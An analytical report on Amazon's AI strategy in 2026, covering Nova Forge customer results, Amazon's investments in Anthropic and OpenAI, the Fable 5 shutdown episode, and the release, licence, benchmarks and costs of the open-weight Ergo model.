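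Qwen's MMLU score of 0.4% probably exaggerates how much knowledge the model lost. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and a score this far below that means the model had almost stopped giving usable answers. In one response that AWS shows, Qwen put an algebra question into the format for customer comments and recorded its emotion as "neutral". The model had learned that format so thoroughly that it used it for everything. Some of Nova's fall to 47% may have the same cause.

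The experiment also doesn't show that a company needs Amazon's data to avoid forgetting. AWS didn't try mixing general text into Qwen's training, which might have protected it too. Amazon's advantage is convenience, since it supplies tested settings and data that it used to train the original model. AWS's *The art and science of hyperparameter optimization on Amazon Nova Forge* warns that a poor choice of learning rate, mixing ratio or checkpoint can silently undermine a training run.

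By December 2026 AWS offered the same customisation tools for Ergo and open-weight models including Qwen, Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron. AWS's *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs* still describes the early checkpoints and Amazon's training data as features of Nova Forge. A company that wants either therefore has to build on the Nova line, most of which Amazon has stopped developing.

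### Reddit's moderation model

Reddit, a discussion site with more than 100,000 communities, gave the fullest account of using Forge. Each community has its own rules and slang, so the same remark may be a threat or a joke depending on the community. Rosa Català, an engineer at Reddit, said at re:Invent that covering them all would take more than 100,000 specialised models. Reddit also needed days or weeks to gather examples of a new kind of abuse and train a model to catch it, and users had no protection in the meantime.

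Reddit began with supervised fine-tuning. It trained Nova on simple moderation tasks first and harder ones later, and had the model output an uncertainty estimate so that people could review the doubtful cases. The new model replaced several older systems. Compared with them, its precision (the share of flagged posts that break the rules) was 26 percentage points higher, and its recall (the share of rule-breaking posts it catches) was 16 points higher.

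The company then went back to the pre-training checkpoint and mixed its own data with Amazon's. Català said this reduced the number of missed threats by 25%. The result suggests that training on a large amount of Reddit conversation taught the model something that labelled examples alone had not.

These are big improvements, and Reddit tested the models against its own moderation decisions, which is the right standard for this job. But Català didn't report the actual precision and recall, and Reddit didn't compare Nova with another good model trained on the same data. The gains are therefore clearer evidence of the value of Reddit's data than of any particular strength of Nova.

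Other users have reported gains in their own fields:

| User | Task | Reported result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Stores team | Questions about shopping | About 10% better | Its model in production |
| GlobalFoundries, a chip manufacturer | Writing code for chip design | 16 points better at new code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Nimbus Therapeutics, a drug developer | Predicting molecules' properties | 20 to 50% better | Claude Sonnet 4 |
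| Appian, a software company | Its own automation language | Expected to be better | Claude Sonnet 4 |

GlobalFoundries and Nimbus both used Nova 2 Lite, a small model, and beat much more capable general models. GlobalFoundries' result is less impressive given that Claude had never been exposed to the company's private code. An employee with a few months' experience of the company's software would have a similar advantage over a brilliant outsider. Companies evidently don't need Nova to get this kind of result, since AWS also advertises an energy company, Exowatt, whose customised version of Qwen's 14-billion-parameter model beat two Claude models at analysing energy markets.

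The Stores team's work is the best evidence of what Amazon's own data can add. The team started from a pre-training checkpoint and added a large amount of shopping data. Bhandarkar said the model also improved on a general test of language understanding, so the shopping data at least did not make it worse outside shopping. He gave no figure for the general improvement, which could have come from Amazon's general training data, since the model was trained on that too.

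### Whether Amazon's data can close a general gap

Training on Amazon's data could have a wider benefit if the skills a model learns carry over between jobs. An agent that learns to plan, use tools and check its own work in Amazon's purchasing software might also do those things in a laboratory. Prasad hoped that training on Amazon's applications would lead to systems that "can learn a new task with minimum input". Amazon Science's *Customizing multiturn AI agents with reinforcement learning* reports that reinforcement learning substantially raised agents' success rates in two uses, a personal assistant and a system for searching documents. But the researchers customised each agent for its use, so the gains don't show that training on one kind of work helps with another.

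Nova 2 showed no obvious advantage even in retail. The customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench has a retail section in which a model handles simulated shoppers' requests. In Amazon's own results, Nova 2 Pro scored 77.7, the same as Gemini 3 Pro Preview, slightly below GPT-5 at 78.3 and slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 77.2. Nova 2 Pro's clear win was on telecom support, where Amazon has far less experience. The benchmark mainly tests whether a model follows a shop's policy and uses its tools correctly, so knowing what people buy might not help much. Amazon may also have made little use of its retail records in training Nova 2.

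Ergo's results fit the idea that Amazon's data helps most with Amazon's work. Ergo beat Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight rival in Amazon's comparison, on all three internal benchmarks, which include held-out tasks from Amazon's businesses. It beat Kimi on only one of the nine public benchmarks. Ergo trailed Kimi most in command-line work (46.2 to 63.3) and scientific computing (21.3 to 35.7).

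The pattern has other possible explanations. Amazon kept the internal tasks out of Ergo's training, but its researchers presumably checked those scores as they developed the model, and they may have favoured the kinds of task that Ergo does well. On Amazon's internal test of very long tasks, Ergo beat Kimi by 20.5 to 13.1, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6. If private data were the main thing a model needed for Amazon's work, Anthropic's model should not have been so far ahead.

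A cleaner test would be to train two copies of a model the same way, give only one Amazon's internal data, and compare them on programming, science and long tasks. Amazon has published no such comparison for Nova or Ergo.

Rivals can also get much of what they need to train similar agents. GeekWire pointed out that Google and Microsoft can train models on their own operations just as Amazon can. A company without a warehouse business can build imitation software for its agents to practise on, as Amazon itself does. Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* describes building these "synthetic gyms", designing tasks for them and checking at scale whether the agents succeeded. Amazon Science also found that agents improved even with relatively little training data, which suggests that competitors don't need records on Amazon's scale to teach an agent a new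 job.

Amazon's real operations are still hard to imitate in some respects. They include awkward cases that the designer of an artificial environment might never think of, and Amazon employs people who can tell whether a chip design or a delivery plan is good. But someone has to turn this work into tasks that a model can attempt safely and a computer can score, and the July cuts in data services may have left fewer people to do it.

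## Why Amazon builds models while funding Anthropic and OpenAI

Turning private records into training tasks is slow and difficult, and Amazon could let other companies build frontier models. It already owns stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI, rents computers to both, and sells both companies' models to its customers.

### The money in both directions

Amazon began investing in Anthropic in 2023. By the end of 2025 it had bought $8.0 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, according to its filing for the first quarter of 2026 (Amazon, 2026). In April 2026 Amazon paid another $5 billion for nonvoting preferred stock and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, which would bring its total investment to as much as $33 billion.

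According to the filing, none of Amazon's further $20 billion is available to Anthropic at first. Money becomes available as Amazon delivers agreed amounts of computing capacity, and Anthropic then decides whether to take it. In exchange, Amazon gets new notes, or common stock if Anthropic has gone public by then. Amazon's announcement described the $20 billion differently, as "tied to certain commercial milestones", which sounds as if Anthropic has to earn the money.

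Amazon could also use up to $5 billion of the total to join Anthropic's later funding rounds. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Amazon had invested $18 billion by June 30, including $5 billion in the latest round, and had $15 billion left to invest. The Next Web's summary of the June admission says Amazon "invests $33 billion in Anthropic", but that figure includes money Amazon had not paid.

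Anthropic promised in April to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. Its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, was published on October 26 and gives a firmer figure of at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036. The deal gives Anthropic up to five gigawatts of capacity, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Anthropic expected to have nearly one gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity by the end of 2026, and in April it was already using more than a million Trainium2 chips.

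Amazon had made a larger deal with OpenAI two months earlier. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion in it. OpenAI would expand its $38 billion AWS contract by $100 billion over eight years and use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity.

Amazon invested the first $15 billion by the end of March. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the terms for the other $35 billion. Amazon may buy the shares at any time, but it must buy them once OpenAI meets certain milestones or lists its shares in the United States. The obligation ends if Amazon has not invested the money by December 31, 2028.

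| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Invested by Amazon | $18 billion (June 30, 2026) | $15 billion (March 31, 2026) |
| Still to come at that date | Up to $15 billion | $35 billion, on conditions |
| Maximum | $33 billion | $50 billion |
| Promised spending on AWS | At least $110 billion over ten years | $138 billion, including $100 billion over eight years |
| Trainium capacity | Up to 5 gigawatts | About 2 gigawatts |

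Both cloud contracts also include obligations about how well Amazon's chips perform. If a future Trainium chip underperforms, Amazon will presumably bear some of the cost.

### How Amazon earns from its rivals

In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon's profit included a gain of $16.8 billion before tax from Anthropic. Amazon had not received any of this in cash. The gain had two parts, which follow different accounting rules:

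1. **The notes.** Amazon revalues its notes every quarter, but the increase stays out of its profit until the notes turn into stock. That quarter, notes that had cost Amazon about $0.4 billion became preferred stock worth about $4.9 billion. Amazon recorded the $4.5 billion difference as profit.
2. **The preferred stock.** Amazon raises the value of this stock when a sale of Anthropic's shares shows that the price has gone up. In February, investors bought shares at a price that valued Anthropic at $380 billion, so Amazon added $12.3 billion to the value of the stock it held.

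Amazon's net income for the quarter was $30.3 billion. The headline of The Next Web's *Amazon’s best quarter in years* calls the quarter "half-built" on the Anthropic gain. Half is slightly too high, because the $16.8 billion gain is before tax and net income is after tax. At the 21% federal tax rate, about $13 billion of the gain would remain, or 44% of net income. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after it has paid for buildings and equipment, had fallen 95% to $1.2 billion.

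In the next quarter, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and Amazon reported $53.4 billion of other income, primarily from Anthropic. This was nearly twice the $27.5 billion it earned from its own operations. Thrift (2026) warns in *Amazon Q2 2026 Earnings* that such gains can reverse. In 2022, a fall in the value of Amazon's stake in the electric vehicle maker Rivian helped push the whole company into a loss.

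Amazon's operating income rose from $17.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $28.1 billion a year later, but its net income fell slightly because the 2025 quarter had included a $9.5 billion gain from its investment in Anthropic (Amazon, 2026).

These swings show how much Amazon depends on Anthropic's fortunes, but little about how well it runs its own business. Amazon doesn't disclose the size of its stake in Anthropic. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) cites estimates that put it at $135 billion to $160 billion in June, or 14 to 17% of the company. A 10% rise in Anthropic's value would add about $14 billion to $16 billion to the value of Amazon's stake, even if it came from Claude taking customers from Nova.

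Cloud revenue is steadier. Anthropic's commitment averages $11 billion a year and OpenAI's additional $100 billion averages $12.5 billion. Together they equal about 13% of AWS's current annual revenue of $184 billion. Much of this money will pay for time on Trainium, so these totals already include the chip revenue. By supplying its own chips, Amazon keeps the profit that would otherwise go to Nvidia.

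Amazon also earns money by selling its rivals' models on Bedrock. When a customer uses Claude through AWS, Amazon runs the model in its data centres and shares the proceeds with Anthropic. More than 100,000 customers run Claude on AWS, about twice the number Amazon gives for its whole Nova family. Cloud marketplaces, including Google's and Microsoft's as well as Amazon's, brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion, up from 11% in 2023.

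OpenAI's newest models came to Bedrock more recently, in late April 2026, when Amazon also began offering Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. By October Amazon had added several GPT-6 models and a trial version of Bedrock Managed Agents, an OpenAI-powered service for building AI agents. AWS is the only outside cloud company that can sell Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of agents.

### Money that comes back

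Some of this looks circular because Amazon gives Anthropic money that Anthropic uses to rent Amazon's chips, according to the full headline of Ars Technica's *Anthropic gets $5B investment from Amazon* (2026). The April fund makes the link particularly close, because Anthropic can draw more money as Amazon delivers more of the capacity Anthropic must pay for.

But Amazon's investments are too small to pay for the contracts. The full $33 billion would cover 30% of what Anthropic has promised to spend on AWS, and the full $50 billion would cover 36% of OpenAI's contract. The rest has to come from customers or other investors. Anthropic can probably find the money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calculates that the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion and took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of 2026.

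Anthropic reported a loss of $80.7 billion for that half-year, but $72.4 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes and similar obligations. Amazon holds notes of this kind. When Anthropic becomes more valuable, the notes become a bigger asset for Amazon and a bigger liability for Anthropic, which records the increase as a loss.

A more serious problem is that if demand for AI fell sharply, Amazon's shares in both developers would lose value just as those companies had less money to spend on AWS. 鲍 reports that AWS had $578 billion of signed contracts still to fulfil at the end of September. The Anthropic and OpenAI commitments add up to $248 billion, so they could make up as much as 43% of that total, depending on how much the two companies have already spent. Amazon is building data centres to meet these orders, and would still own them if its customers couldn't pay.

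### The case for leaving frontier models to others

If AI models become nearly interchangeable, competition will push their prices down towards the cost of running them. The profit will then go to companies that control something scarcer, such as data centres, cheap chips or long relationships with large businesses. On this view, Amazon should sell everyone's models and not care which is best. In June, The Next Web described Bedrock as a service that makes money whichever developer wins, and in July it concluded that Amazon had chosen this strategy.

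Andy Jassy accepts much of the argument, although he also funds Pieter Abbeel's research. In October he predicted that within two or three years, six to eight models would each be able to handle at least 95% of the work customers need done. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Jassy expects most customers to use several models, often within one application, because some will be better at reasoning or programming and others will be faster or cheaper. He thinks Bedrock could become as big as EC2, the service at the core of AWS.

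Jassy cited two toolkits for building AI systems as an example. People once expected Google's TensorFlow to dominate, he said, but PyTorch is now much bigger. This shows that an early leader can lose its position, but it is weaker support for his main point, since most researchers still ended up using one toolkit.

His account of how AWS makes money is more persuasive. Businesses keep their data and applications on AWS, so it's convenient to run AI models there. An agent that works on that data also needs storage, databases and ordinary processors, and AWS charges for these whichever model the agent uses. The results so far fit this account. Customers processed nearly 17 times as many tokens on Bedrock in the third quarter as a year earlier, and AWS had an operating margin of about 39%. Jassy said a cloud provider's margins were about 35 percentage points lower when it got its capacity from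 neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, than when it held data centres on long leases.

Anthropic's growth is the main evidence against the commodity view. Its annualised revenue grew from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $30 billion in April 2026, and its valuation rose from $61.5 billion to $965 billion in little more than a year. Investors evidently don't expect Claude to become interchangeable with other models. That expectation may be wrong, but Amazon's gains on its investment in Anthropic depend on it.

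Customers may find it easier to replace their cloud host than their AI model. Anthropic says Claude is the only frontier model available on all three of the biggest clouds, Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's. A business that insists on Claude may therefore pick the host with the lowest price. The April deal also lets AWS customers use Anthropic's own developer platform through their AWS accounts. Amazon still bills them, but they learn to use Anthropic's tools, which makes it easier to switch clouds and keep using Claude.

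### The case for building one

Amazon needs more bargaining power with Anthropic, and a good model of its own could provide it. Amazon's large stake gives it little control because its preferred stock carries no votes. Google has also committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic and supplies it with computing. The AWS contract is only about 14% of Anthropic's total computing commitments, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion. If Anthropic demanded a larger share of Bedrock's revenue, Amazon could not easily refuse while its customers wanted Claude.

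Selling OpenAI's models already gives Amazon another form of protection, because having two strong suppliers limits what either can demand. An Amazon model would add to that pressure only if customers would accept it in place of Claude, and few would have accepted Nova for difficult work. The bargaining argument therefore supports building a model close to the frontier.

Cost is the second reason, and Amazon has made low cost a selling point of Ergo. A company that uses a supplier's model pays for the computing and the supplier's profit. With its own model on its own chips, Amazon pays only for the computing, but it must first pay to develop the model. If development cost $300 million, in line with DeSantis's "hundreds of millions", and the model saved $1 per million tokens, Amazon would break even after 300 trillion tokens.

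More than 400 million customers used Alexa for Shopping, Amazon's shopping assistant, in the twelve months before Jassy's October remarks. They would each have to use 750,000 tokens to reach 300 trillion, or 750 answers of a thousand tokens each. Shopping questions alone probably wouldn't justify the expense before the model was out of date. Demand from Amazon's other businesses and cloud customers might, especially if they used the model for agents, which can use a hundred thousand tokens on one programming job.

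Cost is a stronger reason for Amazon to build small models than frontier ones. A cheap model can answer most questions about a vacuum cleaner, for example. Amazon can also avoid most of the development cost by running other developers' open-weight models, as it already does on Bedrock.

Rohit Prasad's argument for building models was about control. He said Prime Video and advertising needed models nobody else offered. That was a fair point in 2024, but Amazon has since weakened it by retiring its video generator. Under the February agreement, OpenAI is also to develop customised models for Amazon's customer-facing products. OpenAI says these will "complement" the models Amazon's developers already have, including Nova.

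This arrangement can be good for the products, since Alexa's users don't care who trained the model. But Amazon has to show a competitor what its assistants do badly, and a change in OpenAI's plans could force Amazon to rebuild them. Amazon could reduce the second risk by keeping a decent model of its own in reserve, even if it used OpenAI's every day.

DeSantis's reason for building models in-house is that Amazon can plan its chips and models together. Amazon already does much of this with Anthropic, whose engineers talk to the Trainium designers almost daily. But Anthropic uses several kinds of chip and could shift more of its work to Google's or Nvidia's. Its needs may also differ from those of Amazon's other customers. An internal team could keep advising the chip designers even if Anthropic moved to another supplier.

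None of these reasons is overwhelming, but the effort is small enough for Amazon that they don't have to be. Even $1 billion for a frontier model would be less than half a percent of the roughly $220 billion that Amazon planned to invest in 2026, mostly in AWS. If Jassy is right about commodity models, Amazon will have wasted a small part of its budget, but if he is wrong and a couple of developers have all the best models, they could take much of Bedrock's profit, and Amazon would badly want an alternative. The attempt therefore looks like reasonable insurance, provided the result is good enough to use when Amazon needs it.

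### The warning about Fable 5

In June 2026 Amazon's customers lost access to a leading model when the US government ordered Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for all customers. Before the order, Jassy had reportedly told the US Treasury Secretary that Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information about cyberattacks. *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (Constantin, 2026) relayed this account from *The Wall Street Journal* on June 13, four days before the report of DeSantis's admission.

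According to the report, Jassy was the source of the concerns that led to the order. It is harder to show that Amazon's warning persuaded the government than that it came before the order. Officials may have had other information, and the warning could have confirmed worries they already had. The seriousness of the finding also matters. Much information about cyberattacks is public and useful to defenders, so a model that provides some of it is not necessarily more dangerous than a textbook.

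The Fable line was back on sale by the autumn. On October 29, Amazon listed Claude Fable 5.1 among the models new to Bedrock. Amazon added three other new Claude models in the same period, so its business with Anthropic evidently survived the episode.

The Next Web wrote that the affair raised questions about how Amazon could be both Anthropic's largest investor and its competitor. The obvious suspicion is that Jassy used a safety concern to hurt a rival. Amazon's financial interests make that unlikely:

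- **As an investor,** it had more than $100 billion at stake in Anthropic. If the shutdown had cut Anthropic's value by only 5%, Amazon would have lost about $7 billion to $8 billion on paper.
- **As a supplier,** it stood to lose revenue whenever Anthropic's customers used less computing or Bedrock's customers could not get the model they wanted.
- **As a competitor,** it had almost nothing to gain. Customers who needed Fable 5 for hard problems would have moved to Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Nova 2 was not a realistic substitute.

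If Jassy did prompt the order, he was acting against Amazon's immediate financial interest. OpenAI could have gained from Fable 5's absence, but Amazon's Anthropic holding was worth roughly ten times the $15 billion it had invested in OpenAI. A sincere security concern is therefore the more plausible motive. AWS runs computers for banks, hospitals and governments, so Amazon has its own reasons to fear a model that helps attackers.

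The conflict remains even if Amazon's motive was good. Amazon's engineers can use Claude for their own work, and AWS runs it for customers, so Amazon is well placed to find its weaknesses. Anthropic would reasonably want to hear about a serious flaw before the government does, so that it can check the finding and fix the problem. If Amazon warned Anthropic first and found the response inadequate, going to officials was a defensible next step. If Jassy went to the Treasury Secretary without warning Anthropic first, Anthropic has a reason to share less with Amazon in future, including the details about its models that help Amazon design better chips.

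The opposite temptation, to keep quiet, may be the bigger danger. An investor with more than $100 billion in a company has a strong reason not to mention its product's faults, particularly in the months before the company goes public, and nobody would notice the omission. Anthropic had already filed confidentially for its listing when Jassy reportedly gave his warning.

Any business that relied entirely on Fable 5 had to replace it immediately when it was shut down, which supports Jassy's advice to use several models. The shutdown is less clearly a reason for Amazon to build its own frontier model, because a government that shuts down one company's model for its ability to help with cyberattacks could do the same to Amazon's if it became equally capable.

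Success would also worsen Amazon's conflict of interest. In June 2026, Jassy could warn officials about Claude without much suspicion that he was trying to win Claude's customers, because Amazon had no comparable model to offer them. If DeSantis gets the model he hopes for by June 2027, some of those customers would have a reason to switch to Amazon, and another such warning would be harder to trust.

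## Ergo, and how much of the gap it closed

Amazon released Ergo, its first major language model in a year, at re:Invent on December 1, 2026. *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) cites an account in which DeSantis acknowledged that customers had been asking awkward questions about Amazon's model efforts during that year.

### Design and purpose

Amazon built Ergo for programming and for agents that carry out long business tasks. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token. Lambert calls its architecture fairly standard. Its context window, the amount of text it can process at once, is about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. EconoTimes' *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights, Reports Up to 2,200 Tokens per Second* (2026) reports that its answers can run to 128,000 tokens.

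In one of Amazon's demonstrations, Ergo turned a 31-word prompt into a complete chess game with a computer opponent. The program passed perft, a standard check that counts every legal sequence of moves to a given depth. In another demonstration, Ergo sorted a weekend's worth of customer support email. These examples are weaker evidence of ability than the test scores, because Amazon chose them and chess programs are plentiful on the internet.

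Ergo reads and writes only text, according to TrustList's *Ergo*, so a programmer can't show it a screenshot of a broken web page. The Nova 2 models accept images, so Ergo can't take over all their work.

Amazon publishes the parameters on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. TrustList gives the sizes of the three versions:

| Version | Bits per parameter | Download |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 2.22 TB |
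| MXFP8 | About 8 | 1.17 TB |
| MXFP4 | About 4 for most parameters | 626 GB |

The Hugging Face page lists Ergo at 598 billion parameters, just over half the real number, probably because the smallest version packs two four-bit numbers into each byte and the site counts each pair as one parameter.

Even that version would nearly fill the memory of eight Nvidia H100 chips, leaving little room for the text the model is working on. Few small companies own such a machine, so most of Ergo's users will rent one. Customers who run Ergo themselves can use vLLM and SGLang, the most popular free programs for running models. But Amazon optimised Ergo for its own chips, and TechCrunch was unsure how easy it would be to run elsewhere at first, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

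Amazon used a mix of chips, including Trainium, to post-train Ergo. This doesn't show which chips it used for pre-training, usually the larger job. Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* that Amazon "co-designed and built" the model using Trainium3SR, but that system is for running finished models, so Amazon more likely designed Ergo to run well on it.

### Price and licence

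Bedrock customers pay $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for Ergo. Nova 2 Pro, a much weaker model, cost $1.25 and $10. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20.

Agents also benefit from a lower price for cached input, which is text the system has processed recently and doesn't need to process again. Ergo's cached price is $0.03 per million tokens. Suppose an agent calls the model 50 times and sends the same 100,000 tokens of code each time. At the ordinary input price, that would cost $5. With caching, the first call costs 10 cents and the other 49 cost about 15 cents in total.

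The licence lets anyone run, modify, fine-tune and redistribute Ergo without a fee, subject to conditions and an acceptable-use policy. The main exception is that companies offering Ergo as a service need a separate agreement with Amazon if their gross revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $20 million in any twelve months. Florian Brand, who discussed Ergo with Lambert on his podcast, calls this a revenue-sharing licence and says such licences are becoming more common.

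The threshold counts all of a company's revenue, not just what it earns from Ergo, so Google and Microsoft would need Amazon's agreement to sell access to the model on their clouds, even if few customers used it. The threshold doesn't affect a bank that runs Ergo on its own computers for its own staff, because the bank isn't offering the model as a service. The licence is generous for most businesses, but it isn't an open-source licence, as KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) points out.

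The acceptable-use policy is harder to enforce on downloaded copies, because Amazon can cut off a Bedrock customer who breaks it but can't switch off a model on somebody else's computer. It also can't take back the parameters once people have downloaded them, so any testing for dangerous abilities had to come before the release.

### Why Amazon chose open weights

Amazon says its customers asked for an open-weight model, particularly one from an American company. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Matt Wood of AWS told Fried (*Amazon is entering the AI price wars*, 2026) that he saw a gap for a capable open-weight model from "a trusted, U.S. based organization". The Rundown AI cites a *Wired* report that the United States might restrict Chinese AI companies, which would make depending on their models riskier.

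Customers also want control, including the ability to keep running the same version of a model for as long as they like. Herrera reports that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, wrote on X, "Fine-tune it, modify it, and build it into your commercial products."

In July 2026 Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, said that companies were shifting towards cheaper open models to control costs (Nolan, *Companies are shifting toward cheaper open‑source AI models to rein in costs*, 2026). Vogels had a commercial reason to say so, since Amazon hosts such models and was building one. But Ergo's American rivals evidently saw the same demand, as Meta, Nvidia and the startups Thinking Machines and Reflection all offered open-weight models by the time Ergo appeared.

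Amazon can afford to give Ergo away because it earns money whenever a customer runs the model on Bedrock. A developer with no data centres has to charge for the model itself. Lambert sees the same reasoning at Nvidia. Both companies make chips, so both gain if good models become cheap and plentiful and people need more computing to run them.

Amazon probably also had a defensive reason for choosing an open model. A closed one would have competed on Bedrock with Claude and GPT-6, which are better at most difficult work, and price would have been almost its only advantage. An open model can serve customers those two can't, such as companies that must keep everything on their own machines. It also faces weaker competition, at least from American developers.

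The licence works against this plan somewhat, because a model spreads faster when any cloud can host it. Lambert wants to know whether developers are making money from revenue-sharing licences, because that will probably determine whether the new supply of American open models lasts.

### The scores

Amazon published results for Ergo on twelve tests, three of its own and nine public. Most of the figures below are pass@1 scores, the percentage of tasks a model completes with one attempt at each. Of the four rival models, only Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is open-weight.

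| Test | What it covers | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Automating business tasks | 70.0 | 73.3 | 76.4 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Jobs at the command line | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 58.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific computing at the command line | 21.3 | 35.7 | 70.2 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
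| FrontierML | Machine learning | 24.5 | 29.6 | 53.5 | 57.5 | 42.9 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's own) | Software engineering | 65.4 | 58.6 | 78.7 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| Code Quality (Amazon's own) | How well the model writes code | 32.1 | 28.1 | 51.6 | 49.6 | 45.2 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own) | Very long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 72.6 | 60.1 | 44.9 |

On DeepSWE, Ergo is one point behind Fable 5.2 and ahead of both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The result is not that impressive, because the test now hardly separates good models. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, scored 69.2, only six points below Fable 5.2. The same two models are 52 points apart on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

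The most useful tests are therefore the ones on which older models did badly. In Terminal-Bench, an agent types commands to a computer to install, run and repair software without human help. The science version uses research computing tasks. Ergo completed 21.3% of them, well above GPT-5.5's 6.3% but far below Fable 5.2's 70.2%.

The gap is just as wide on Ultra Long Horizon, where Ergo finished about one task in five and Fable 5.2 finished nearly three in four. A small difference in reliability can produce a gap this large because a long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong. If a task has 100 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 37% of its attempts. At 98%, it succeeds in only 13%. Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, so good checking also helps.

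Amazon's best result is on AutomationBench-AA. Ergo scored slightly higher than both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, every score comes from an independent public leaderboard, and the test still separates old models from new ones (GPT-5.5 scored 47.3). Ergo also did well on Briefcase-AA, another independently run test of professional work. On its Elo ratings, the system used in chess, Ergo's 1,615 is above GPT-6 Astra's 1,570 but below Opus 5.5's 1,797. On the usual Elo scale, the 182-point gap to Opus means Ergo's work would beat Opus's about 26% of the time.

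The charts at the top of Amazon's announcement show Ergo in second place on both DeepSWE and AutomationBench-AA, but they leave out Fable 5.2. In Amazon's full table, which includes Fable 5.2, Ergo is third on both.

Amazon also claims that Ergo is the best American open-weight model on all seven coding tests it reports. That is correct for the models in its table, and some of the margins are large, such as 46.2 to 12.9 over Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small on Terminal-Bench 4.0. But Ergo was not the best on every test of professional work. On GDPval-AA, in which models produce documents and spreadsheets, it came sixth of the eight open-weight models, behind Inkling and Meta's Muse Spark Open. The scores on that test are so close that the order may not mean much, and Ergo even beat Fable 5.2 on it.

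Amazon's comparison also leaves out some rivals. KIberblick notes that it doesn't include any model from DeepSeek. Amazon included Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which came last on all twelve tests, but Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 Super on the same day as Ergo. Amazon also claims the best open-weight score on FrontierSWE, another programming test, but Ergo leads the Chinese model GLM 5.3 by only 1.3 points. Amazon ran Ergo's test itself and took GLM's score from a public leaderboard, so a difference in method could explain the lead.

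### FMR-Bench and its held-out tasks

The three internal tests make up FMR-Bench, which Amazon's Frontier Model Research group built from real work in the company's businesses, from retail to chip design. The scores for AI SWE and Ultra Long Horizon are the percentage of tasks completed, while the Code Quality score comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for judging the code.

Amazon kept the data for these tasks out of Ergo's training, and argues that this makes them the most objective measure of how Ergo will do on customers' problems. This guards against leaked answers, which can inflate scores on public tests. Rivals are unlikely to have seen the tasks either, because they are private.

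Holding out the tasks doesn't make the test neutral. If Amazon trained Ergo on other work from the same businesses, that training would have covered Amazon's usual tools and coding habits, while Kimi's would not. Amazon's researchers also chose which tasks to include.

Ergo did better against Kimi on Amazon's internal tests than on the public ones, which suggests that the internal tests somewhat favor Amazon's own model. Another explanation is that Moonshot tuned Kimi to the public tests, which raised its scores there but not on Amazon's private ones. An outside group could determine which explanation is right by testing both models on private tasks from a third company.

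FMR-Bench still seems to measure something real, since the best closed models rank highest and Nemotron 3 Ultra ranks last, as on most public tests.

That makes the result useful to customers whose work resembles Amazon's. For example, an online retailer that maintains a lot of Java code could reasonably expect Ergo to perform better on its work than the public rankings suggest. Terminal-Bench Science would be a better guide for a laboratory.

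### Speed and cost

Amazon argues mainly that Ergo does good work quickly and cheaply. On AI SWE, it took an average of 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task, compared with 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi. Amazon calls this "50% faster", meaning that Kimi took about 50% longer. Ergo's time was 34% shorter and its cost 11% lower.

AWS also says that Ergo completed these tasks about 3.5 times as fast as Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. That implies roughly 50 minutes and $14 per task for Opus. But Opus passed 85.3% of the tasks and Ergo 65.4%, so Ergo failed more than twice as often. The Rundown AI therefore advises customers to compare the cost of an accepted result, including retries and human review. A simple formula for this is:

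cost per accepted result = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ pass rate

The table applies the formula to Amazon's figures.

| Model | Pass rate | Cost of an attempt | Accepted result, free checking | Accepted result, $25 check | Accepted result, $60 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo | 65.4% | $1.41 | $2 | $40 | $94 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 58.6% | $1.58 | $3 | $45 | $105 |
| Opus 5.5 | 85.3% | About $14 | $17 | $46 | $87 |

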